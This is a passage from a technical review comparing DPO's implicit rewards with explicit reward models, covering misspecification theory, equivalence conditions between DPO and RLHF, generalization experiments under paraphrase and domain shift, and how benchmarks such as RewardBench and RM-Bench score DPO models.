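Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the problem of a limited policy class geometrically. A reward function assigns a number to every response, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per prompt-response pair. The implicit rewards that a network can express form a surface with far fewer dimensions. The true reward usually lies off this surface, in which case statisticians call the estimation problem misspecified. With unlimited labels, DPO selects the point on the surface that minimizes

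Σ over pairs of n(pair) · KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted probability)

where n(pair) is the number of times that judges compared the pair. In effect, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface. Because of the weights, the result depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain most often.

Their example uses the same one-number policy, but with rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between A and C. DPO then sets t so that βt matches the reward gap between A and C, which is 1. With β = 10, t is 0.1, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. B, the best response, has become less likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97.

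RLHF with an accurate reward model would choose t ≈ −0.05, which would raise the average reward to 2.02 and make A less likely relative to C. RLHF's policy would therefore misclassify almost every stored pair, even though it is better than DPO's policy, which classifies almost all of them correctly. If the dataset consisted mainly of comparisons between A and B, DPO would move t in the right direction.

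The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each stored response during training. The loss on a pair becomes −log σ(βΔ + δ_w − δ_l), where δ_w and δ_l are the offsets of the preferred and rejected responses. A penalty restricts the offsets to reward changes that would leave RLHF's solution unchanged, at least for small moves away from the reference policy.

In the example, adding equal amounts to the rewards of A and B is such a change, because any t that makes A more likely makes B less likely. Relative to C, the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can split them into offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. With β = 10, the implicit rewards give t = −0.05, which is RLHF's solution. The policy class and the dataset stay the same, but the policy no longer has to fit the part of the reward that it can't express.

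Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, among other models, after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the AuxDPO model generated the correct answer 39.3% of the time, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% for the untrained baseline. AuxDPO also improved accuracy on preference pairs. These results measure correctness and ranking, not how often a judge preferred one model's responses to another's. The supporting theory applies when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference, but common settings such as 0.1 let the policy move much further away.

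### A disputed condition for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption. For every recorded pair, RLHF's optimal policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one:

π*(y_w|x) > π*(y_l|x)

This fails if the reference policy favors the rejected response strongly enough, specifically when

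log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ≤ −[r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)]/β

Their theorem claims that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if no pair in the dataset satisfies this inequality.

The inequality gives the correct condition for the optimal policy π* to misrank a pair, but the standard derivation doesn't need the assumption. The formula for the preference probability, σ(βΔ) with Δ computed for π*, is an algebraic identity. If most judges prefer y_w, this identity implies that π* favors y_w more than the reference policy did, but not that π* gives y_w the higher probability.

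In the example with two responses, raising β from 0.5 to 1 changes RLHF's optimal probabilities to about 0.60 for the response with reward 0 and 0.40 for the response with reward 1. The preferred response is now less likely than the other, so the assumption fails. Judges still prefer it 73% of the time, and DPO now needs Δ = 1. This multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e, from 0.25 to 0.68, which gives a probability of 0.40. DPO and RLHF reach the same policy even though the supposed condition for their equivalence doesn't hold.

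This failure of ranking accuracy affects both routes. The shared policy has the correct implicit reward for the pair but ranks the two responses incorrectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also produce such a policy, which they describe as RLHF's optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

They also raise the practical concern that DPO's gradient weakens before the policy corrects its ranking. How much it weakens depends on β. If the reference policy favors the rejected response by 5 in log-probability and β is 0.1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5β at the start to 0.38β when the two responses become equally likely. With an initial difference of 50, it would fall to 0.007β. Yang and colleagues' alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints that favor a correct ranking. Correct ranking may be a useful goal, but adding these constraints changes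 RLHF's objective, and the equivalence doesn't require a correct ranking.

### Why accuracy on stored pairs can't replace win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which measures of a model are consistent with the way preference data arises. They set two requirements:

- If there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each always give one response, the model's score must increase with the probability that judges prefer its response.
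- If a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be the same weighted average of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

They prove that only one family of measures meets both requirements:

E[h(probability that the model's response beats the opponent's)]

The average is over the prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses, and h is any increasing function. When h(p) = p, the measure is the ordinary win rate.

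Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second requirement because it doesn't measure how often the model would produce the stored responses. In Azar and colleagues' example, one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and another gives them probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. Both policies classify the only stored pair, the first two responses, equally well. If the three responses beat a fixed baseline 60%, 40% and 10% of the time, the first policy has a win rate of 55% and the second 12%.

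A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate either. One reason is that the loss doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset. Even on fresh responses, the loss only measures how well the implicit reward predicts the judges' choices. If a policy produces only equally good responses, its average loss can't fall below 0.693, because the judges are equally likely to choose either response in each pair. A policy that produces both good and terrible responses can have a lower loss if its implicit reward strongly favors the good ones.

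The argument rules out accuracy as a substitute for win rate, but the two could still be correlated in practice. The argument is also about evaluating policies, so a more accurate reward model could still help train a better policy.

Zhang and Ranganath tested a version of this possibility with the language model Pythia-2.8B. A judge model both labelled the training pairs and measured the win rates, so its preferences were perfect by construction. The learned reward models were 82.8% accurate on OpenAssistant data and 81.4% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table gives the best win rate over the starting model across four values of β.

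| Dataset | Training signal | Learned reward model | Judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Standard RLHF reward | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| OpenAssistant | Win probability | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic | Standard RLHF reward | 70.5% | 55.1% |
| Anthropic | Win probability | 69.9% | 68.4% |

In the rows for the standard reward, the judge supplied the log-odds of its preference, which correspond to that reward. Although the judge was a perfect source of preferences, using it gave no consistent benefit. Win rate was related to the training loss that PPO reached, but not clearly to whether PPO used the judge or a learned model. Zhang and Ranganath attribute RLHF's disappointing results to the difficulty of optimization. For the standard reward, switching to the judge also changed more than accuracy, because the judge compared each response with a newly sampled opponent, which adds noise,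 while the learned reward model scored the response alone.

### The size of the gap

Most of these theorems prove that a gap can exist by constructing one case, and the gap in that case may be negligible. One of Shi and colleagues' examples shows that RLHF can lose to DPO even with a larger reward class. RLHF learns exaggerated rewards and pushes the policy too far, but the two policies' values are both about 0.89 and differ by only 0.000005. The proof is valid, though nobody could detect such a small difference in a language model.

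Applying these results to a real model would require knowing things nobody can observe directly, such as the true reward and whether the network can represent it. The finite-sample bounds apply to linear models and contain unknown constants. The value that Shi and colleagues analyze also subtracts a KL penalty, so a difference in value doesn't translate directly into a difference in win rate.

The examples show that one policy can beat another with the same reward accuracy, and that a policy that misclassifies nearly every stored pair can beat one that classifies nearly all of them correctly. A higher win rate for online training therefore isn't evidence of a more accurate reward model, though it is compatible with one.

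## Controlled comparisons of classification accuracy

In theory, either kind of classifier could be more accurate, so the first claim has to be tested empirically. The fairest test is to train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same base model on the same preference pairs, then compare their reward accuracy on held-out pairs. Shi and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and found that the explicit models gained an accuracy lead over the DPO policies as training pairs became scarcer. Two larger studies use the same design on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

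The results depend heavily on whether the test pairs are in distribution (held out from the training dataset) or out of distribution (drawn from elsewhere). Out-of-distribution pairs are closer to online training, where the reward model scores responses from a policy that didn't produce its training data.

### Six preference datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) started from three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained both classifiers on one of three datasets: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback, or Arena (conversations from a website where people compare two chatbots). They then tested each classifier on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others, including Reddit summaries, long answers to questions,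 and a second large chat dataset called Nectar.

Lin and colleagues chose training settings separately for each classifier, based on accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The explicit models trained for one pass over the data, and the DPO policies for two passes with β = 0.03. In the search with Gemma-7B, the best settings gave 81.4% accuracy for the explicit model and 80.5% for the implicit reward. Accuracy varied by no more than 2.4 points across the settings for either classifier, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the main results.

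The table gives accuracies averaged over three training runs. The out-of-distribution figures also average over the five other datasets.

| Base model | Training data | In distribution, explicit | In distribution, implicit | Out of distribution, explicit | Out of distribution, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3% | 74.6% | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
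| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

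In distribution, the two kinds of classifier were about equally accurate. The explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments, and average accuracy over the nine rows was 76.6% for the explicit models and 76.7% for the implicit rewards. The gaps were larger in individual rows. With Gemma-7B, the implicit reward led by 3.6 points on HH-RLHF, while the explicit model led by 2.6 points on UltraFeedback.

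The explicit model had the higher average out-of-distribution accuracy in every row. Lin and colleagues report that it was more accurate in over 90% of these comparisons, and that the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. Some of the smaller gaps are within the variation between training runs. For Gemma-7B trained on Arena, the gap is 1 point, but the explicit model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across runs.

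Changing the dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points for the explicit models and 13 for the implicit rewards, far more than the difference between the two classifiers. Part of this loss may come from the change of judges rather than from how the networks generalize. People labelled HH-RLHF and Arena, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and a classifier that has learned one judge's preferences will misclassify some pairs labelled by the other.

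The explicit model's lead was also less uniform on individual datasets. Gemma-2B was tested on 15 combinations of a training dataset and a different test dataset. The implicit reward was ahead in four of them, by at most 1.3 points. The explicit model's largest lead was 5 points, when it was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar.

### Prompt shift and response shift

Switching datasets changes the prompts, the responses and often the judges together. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B.

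One experiment tested a shift in prompts by training both reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labelers had judged both sets. A second experiment tested a shift in responses by training both models on UltraFeedback and testing them on its validation prompts, with new responses in place of the stored ones. Half of the test used responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the other half used responses from a Llama-3-8B model after iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by the same procedure as the original ones. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests.

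The response test isolates its variable better than the prompt test. Summaries of news articles and Reddit posts differ in wording as well as subject, so changing the prompts also changes the responses. The response test also matches online training more closely when the online prompts come from the same source as the preference pairs. Iterative DPO can shift both prompts and responses at once, and when Lin and colleagues ran it, labels from the explicit reward model led to a better policy than labels from the implicit one.

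These results show a pattern but not its cause. The two classifiers use the same backbone, dataset and loss, and they fit the training pairs about equally well.

### How one training step changes each reward

Razin and colleagues (last revised January 2026) trace the difference to how each reward responds to training. They consider one gradient step of size η on a preference pair (prompt x, preferred response y_w, rejected response y_l) and ask how it changes the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′.

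To keep the formulas readable, they assume that the backbone is fixed. The step then changes only the weights u in the explicit model, or only the output matrix in the policy. The explicit reward is u · h(x, y), so the step moves u in the direction of h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l). The reward of the other response changes by

change in r(x′, y′) = ηg · h(x′, y′) · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)]

where g = σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)). Like the weight in DPO's gradient, g is larger when the model orders the training pair incorrectly.

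The product of two representations is large when they point in similar directions, so the reward of y′ rises if its representation is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected response's. The words in y′ affect this change in reward only through the representation. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so what the explicit model learns from one response can carry over to another that shares none of its words.

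The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its formula compares each position i in y′ with each position j in the two training responses:

change in implicit reward of y′ ≈ ηgβ² · [S(y_w) − S(y_l)]

S(y) = Σ_i Σ_j ρ_ij · (h′_i · h_j)

Here h′_i represents the prompt x′ and the part of y′ before its i-th token, and h_j represents the prompt x and the part of y before its j-th token. Similar representations still produce large products, but each product now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

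ρ_ij = 1[y′_i = y_j] − p_j(y′_i) − p′_i(y_j) + Σ_v p′_i(v) · p_j(v)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Here p′_i and p_j are the policy's next-token probabilities at the two positions, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

When the tokens match, ρ_ij is positive and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. When they differ, ρ_ij can be negative. This is most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as with synonyms. Making one synonym more likely tends to make the other less likely, so training on a preferred response can lower the implicit reward of its paraphrase.

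An invented example with one-word responses shows the difference. A prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and training takes one step on a pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no". Suppose the backbone represents "yes", "sure", "no" and "never" by the vectors (1, 0), (0.9, 0.3), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.4). The last two columns each omit a positive factor shared by all four words.

| Response | Probability before the step | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
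|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 40% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| "sure" | 30% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| "no" | 20% | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| "never" | 10% | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Both classifiers learn to rank "yes" above "no". The explicit model also learns to rank "sure" above "never", because the representations of these two words resemble those of the training responses. The implicit rewards of "sure" and "never" fall by the same amount, so the step doesn't teach the implicit model to rank one above the other.

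### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that more training doesn't help the implicit reward in cases like this one. The theorem has several conditions:

- The backbone stays fixed.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Both classifiers are capable of ordering all the training pairs correctly.
- The learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge.
- The test responses are also single tokens, and none of them appears in the training responses.

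Under these conditions, both classifiers eventually order every training pair correctly. But the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, regardless of the backbone's representations.

The output matrix has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. When responses are one token long, a training step on a preference pair changes only the rows for the preferred and rejected tokens. The rows for unseen tokens never change, so the ratio between the probabilities of two unseen tokens stays the same as under the reference policy. Their implicit rewards are therefore always equal, and each tie counts as half a correct answer.

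The explicit model can do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Its weights gradually turn towards a particular direction u*, the shortest vector for which

u* · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)] ≥ 1

holds for every training pair. After enough training, the explicit model orders correctly every test pair that u* orders correctly. If the backbone represents agreement and disagreement in a consistent way, u* will work for new words too. If it doesn't, the explicit model may also fail.

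The theorem describes an extreme case, since real responses contain many tokens, most of which also appear in the training data. In practice, training also changes the backbone, which adds terms to both formulas that are hard to interpret and depend on the architecture. The result also applies only to new responses. Im and Li (2025) proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the possible responses stay the same.

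### Rewording agreement and disagreement

To test the mechanism in full networks, Razin and colleagues used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". The agreeing response was always preferred. They trained all the weights of both classifiers on 80 prompts, using four base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

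The explicit and implicit reward models both scored 100% on the original responses, including on 40 new prompts. Razin and colleagues then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. The direction u*, computed from the base models before reward-model training, ordered all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others, so the representations already contained enough information for the explicit models to rank the paraphrases.

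An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the 50% in the theorem. The implicit rewards consistently ranked disagreement above agreement, rather than just failing to recognize the paraphrases. The formula allows this because the longer responses share some tokens and compete over others.

The wording of the test may have contributed to such an extreme result. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My". In the training data, two of the four disagreeing responses begin that way, and no agreeing response does. Training would have made the model less likely to begin a response with "My", which would lower the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. The theory describes this kind of superficial cue, but the test has only two paraphrases on each side, so the 2% result is weak evidence of how an implicit reward would handle rewording in general.

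### Chat and math data

Razin and colleagues ran a broader experiment on six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both classifiers on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They ran each combination three times and checked that the two classifiers fitted their training data equally well, with accuracy above 99.3% in all settings.

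The test pairs fell into three groups. The first consisted of held-out pairs from the training dataset. The second had similar content but different wording, which Razin and colleagues call a token-level shift. For models trained on UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the held-out responses with as little overlap as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 had kept their meaning. For models trained on RewardMATH, they used a different set of math pairs, taken from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

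The third group covered domain shift, with math and code for the models trained on chat, and chat and code for the models trained on math.

The table also gives the reward margin, which is the absolute difference between the two responses' rewards, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards on the test set.

| Training data | Test pairs | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, explicit | Margin, implicit |
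|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

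The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones under both token-level shifts. On the English paraphrases of UltraFeedback, they scored 68.7% against 57.9% and were ahead in all 18 comparisons between models trained from the same base. Their lead was smaller on the translations, at 2.9 points for French and 5 points for Spanish, although translation changes nearly every word and might be expected to widen the gap. The explicit models also lost accuracy when the wording changed, by about 9 points on average.

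They were also well ahead on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that new responses from the same source resemble the training responses in meaning but seldom repeat their wording. On RewardMATH, both classifiers had close to the maximum accuracy in distribution, which left little room for a difference.

The result reversed when models trained on chat judged math and code. The implicit rewards scored 73.7% on RewardBench's math pairs and 83.0% on its code pairs, compared with 51.3% and 75.4% for the explicit models. On RewardMATH's pairs, both scored about 59%. After training on math, the implicit rewards again did better on code, with 74.0% against 60.4%, but all accuracies for both classifiers on the UltraFeedback pairs were below the 50% expected from guessing.

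Both experiments test on RewardBench's math pairs. The implicit reward was 22 points more accurate than the explicit model after training on chat, but 47 points less accurate after training on math. Which classifier is better can therefore depend as much on how the training data relates to the test data as on the form of the reward. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit reward succeeded under domain shift and leave the question to future work.

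Each test set contained only 200 pairs. At an accuracy of 70%, this gives a standard error of about 3 points, and averaging over six base models doesn't remove it, because all six were tested on the same pairs. The gaps on paraphrases, math and held-out UltraFeedback pairs are too large for this to matter much, but the 2.9-point gap on French translations is less certain.

The explicit models had larger reward margins in every row of the table. In earlier work, Razin and colleagues showed that rewards with little variation make it harder for reinforcement learning to improve a policy, so larger margins may be an advantage apart from accuracy. But the absolute margin doesn't depend on whether the preferred response got the higher reward. After training on chat, the explicit models had larger margins and were wrong more often than the implicit rewards on math and code. Online DPO uses a reward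 model only to pick a winner and a loser, so the size of the margin doesn't directly affect the label.

### Is the implicit reward worse because it must also generate?

An older explanation for the accuracy gap is that the policy has a harder task to learn. Many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. An explicit reward model only has to recognize a good response, whereas DPO trains the policy to generate one as well. If a policy could classify correctly only by learning to generate, its accuracy should be lower on such problems.

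The theorem by Razin and colleagues on correct and incorrect responses contradicts this, because under it a perfect classifier can remain a poor generator. One such policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ above that of every incorrect response. Because the rescaling can only lower the probabilities, the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β), which is the theorem's limit.

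With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is e^10, or about 22,000. If correct responses have a total probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy, their total probability under the new policy can stay at or below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. A policy whose implicit reward never misclassifies a pair may therefore produce only about one correct response in 45 million samples.

The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, and DPO training might not find one. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment provides evidence that it can, since the implicit rewards classified slightly better than the explicit models even though the policies produced no valid cycles. Razin and colleagues used networks of 10 points each, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They got similar results with 8 or 12 points and with different learning rates and values of β. They sampled only one route per network, so the policies may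 still have had a very small chance of producing a valid cycle.

The need to generate therefore can't be a general reason for lower classification accuracy. It could still affect the quality of the final policy, which Swamy and colleagues address in their argument about generation and verification.

Razin and colleagues tested two more explanations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The implicit reward uses the representations of unfinished responses, which may be misleading, while the explicit reward uses only the representation of the complete response, so they trained an explicit model on the average of all the representations in a response. The implicit reward also subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy, so they trained an implicit model without this term. With either change, the explicit models still did better on new wordings, and the implicit ones did as well or better on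 math and code.

Generative judges keep the policy's output matrix. Trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, they scored 71.4% in distribution and 66.6% under token-level shift, closer to the explicit models than to the implicit rewards. They were also similarly weak under domain shift, at 61.6%. Keeping the output matrix therefore does not by itself explain the implicit rewards' lower accuracy. Unlike both other classifiers, the implicit reward depends on the probability of each token in the response. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the judges were trained with a different loss.

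### Data size and domain

The two studies disagree about in-distribution accuracy. On UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model led by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B, by 2.6 with Gemma-7B and not at all with Mistral-7B. Razin and colleagues measured a lead of 10.6 points.

The amount of training data is the most likely reason. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five epochs, by which point both classifiers had almost memorized them. Lin and colleagues trained on about fifty times as many pairs for one or two epochs. A larger set of responses includes more ways of wording a good one, which should make token overlap less of a handicap for the policy. The GPT-2 results of Shi and colleagues also support this explanation. However, the first two studies also used different base models and values of β, and neither varied the number of pairs while keeping everything else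 fixed.

A second disagreement is about math and code. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B classifiers on RewardBench, whose reasoning section consists of math and code pairs.

| Training data | Reasoning accuracy, explicit | Reasoning accuracy, implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |

Only the classifiers trained on Arena, the smallest of the three datasets, show the same pattern as Razin and colleagues' results. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model led by 11 points, whereas Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward well ahead on the same benchmark's math and code pairs. Most of the discrepancy comes from the explicit models, which averaged about 63% on those pairs in the smaller experiment. The implicit reward's advantage under domain shift may therefore be limited to small training sets.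 Training both classifiers on increasing numbers of chat pairs and testing them on math and code could settle this.

More recent results don't resolve these disagreements. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across different kinds of preferences, includes a DPO model from the Tulu 3 family. This model's implicit reward was higher for the right response in 55.4% of pairs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 64.7%. The gap is in the expected direction, but the two models come from different developers and were trained on different data.

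The first claim is best supported when the content is familiar but the wording is new. Explicit models were more accurate in this setting in both studies, usually by a few points, and by about 11 points on paraphrased chat after training on only 2,000 pairs. On held-out pairs from a large training dataset, neither type of model was consistently more accurate, and the evidence on new domains is contradictory. The cases that favor explicit models are also the most relevant to online training with familiar prompts, which mainly requires the reward model to judge new wordings.

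## Benchmark scores of released reward models and DPO models

Controlled experiments cover only a few base models and datasets. Researchers can compare many more models on benchmarks, because scoring a released model on a fixed set of preference pairs requires no training. However, these models differ in many ways besides whether their reward is implicit or explicit.

### How a benchmark scores a DPO model

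*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The benchmark measures reward accuracy, so Lambert and colleagues score a DPO model by running both the policy and its reference policy on the two responses.

The reference policy must be the one DPO training started from. An implicit reward is often a small difference between two large log-probabilities, so a different reference can easily change which response scores higher. In the earlier example, the trained policy gave the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −52 and −50, and the implicit reward ordered them correctly. If a benchmark used a different reference model that gave them −48 and −49, the changes would appear to be −4 and −1, and the implicit reward would order the same pair incorrectly.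 When Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but incorrect reference model, accuracy fell to roughly chance.

Leaving out the reference policy is the same as setting its probability to 1 for every response. The benchmark then measures ranking accuracy. Lambert and colleagues rescored 14 DPO models this way, and average accuracy fell for all of them, by 4.5 to 18.0 points. For the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 2 DPO 13B, accuracy fell by 10 points on ordinary chat and by 37 on safety, but rose by 2 on reasoning. None of the 14 models lost more than 1.6 points on reasoning. Many of the reasoning pairs contrast correct code with an almost identical version with a bug, and a language model may assign the correct version a higher probability even before preference training.

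By contrast, three Qwen 1.5 chat models gained 25 to 36 points of accuracy on ordinary chat when scored without a reference policy. Their developers say they used DPO but don't name the reference policy, so the benchmark may have paired the models with the wrong one. This would explain why, with a reference, they scored only 54% to 62% on chat pairs that most other DPO models ordered correctly over 90% of the time.

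Scoring rules also vary between studies. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the reference probability to 1 when no reference is available, so their results can mix reward accuracy with ranking accuracy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports accuracy with a length-normalized reward, which can also reverse a result. For example, a 100-token response with a log-ratio of 5 scores higher in total than a 20-token response with a log-ratio of 2, but lower per token (0.05 versus 0.1).

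### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues scored over 80 models. The benchmark has five sections:

- Chat contains pairs with a fairly clear difference in quality.
- Chat Hard contains trick questions and responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety tests whether a model prefers refusals to dangerous requests and helpful answers to harmless ones that sound alarming.
- Reasoning covers math and code.
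- Prior Sets contains test pairs from four older datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Reddit summaries. It has half the weight of the other sections in the overall score.

The table shows three explicit reward models and three DPO models from the top 20.

| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 89.0% | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 74.3% |
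| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 81.4% | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 79.3% | 96.9% | 58.1% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 77.4% | 96.6% | 55.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1% | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | DPO | 73.4% | 91.6% | 62.5% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 53.5% |

Separately trained classifiers took the first seven places, but below the top, much of their lead came from Prior Sets. RM-Mistral-7B was 3.2 points ahead of Tulu 2 DPO 70B overall. Without Prior Sets, its lead would have been only 0.8 points, and StableLM would have beaten both.

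On Prior Sets, the DPO models in the top 20 scored between 48% and 56%, while the explicit models scored between 71% and 75%. Lambert and colleagues do not determine the cause of this gap. Some explicit models, such as UltraRM-13B, had trained on other pairs from the same datasets, which would give them an advantage. But the Starling models had not, and Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4%.

The implicit form of the reward is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points by itself, because Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on the same data and found much smaller gaps on unfamiliar datasets. The released DPO models probably learned from preferences that differ from those in the older datasets.

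### RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench because many benchmark pairs contrast a strong model's response with a weak model's, so a classifier can get them right by recognizing the strong model's style. In most RM-Bench pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and one contains an error. For example, the correct answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, while the incorrect answer says entanglement. One explicit reward model scored these answers 4.48 and 4.47, and scored a longer version of the incorrect answer 4.66.

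Each correct and incorrect response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is the accuracy on pairs where the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy is for pairs with matching styles, and hard accuracy is for pairs where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

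Explicit reward models took the first 13 places among nearly 40 models. The leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, but its accuracy fell from 89.0% on easy comparisons to 46.6% on hard ones. The best DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, came 14th with 64.8%. Its 69.4% on hard comparisons was the highest in the top 20, but it scored only 57.5% on easy ones, so it favored plainer responses rather than ignoring style. This could result from its training or from scoring it without a reference policy, which tends to favor short responses. Tulu 2 DPO 13B had the usual, opposite bias, with 86.9% on easy comparisons and 37.7% on hard ones, so implicit rewards are not generally resistant to style.

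Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison for four of the preference datasets used to train both DPO models and explicit reward models in the Tulu 2.5 family.

| Training data | Explicit reward model | DPO with reference policy | DPO without reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

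The DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than the explicit reward models on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference policy is responsible, because the DPO models' accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points without it. This drop confirms that a DPO model needs its reference policy for scoring, but it doesn't explain why the DPO models beat explicit reward models, which don't use a reference policy.

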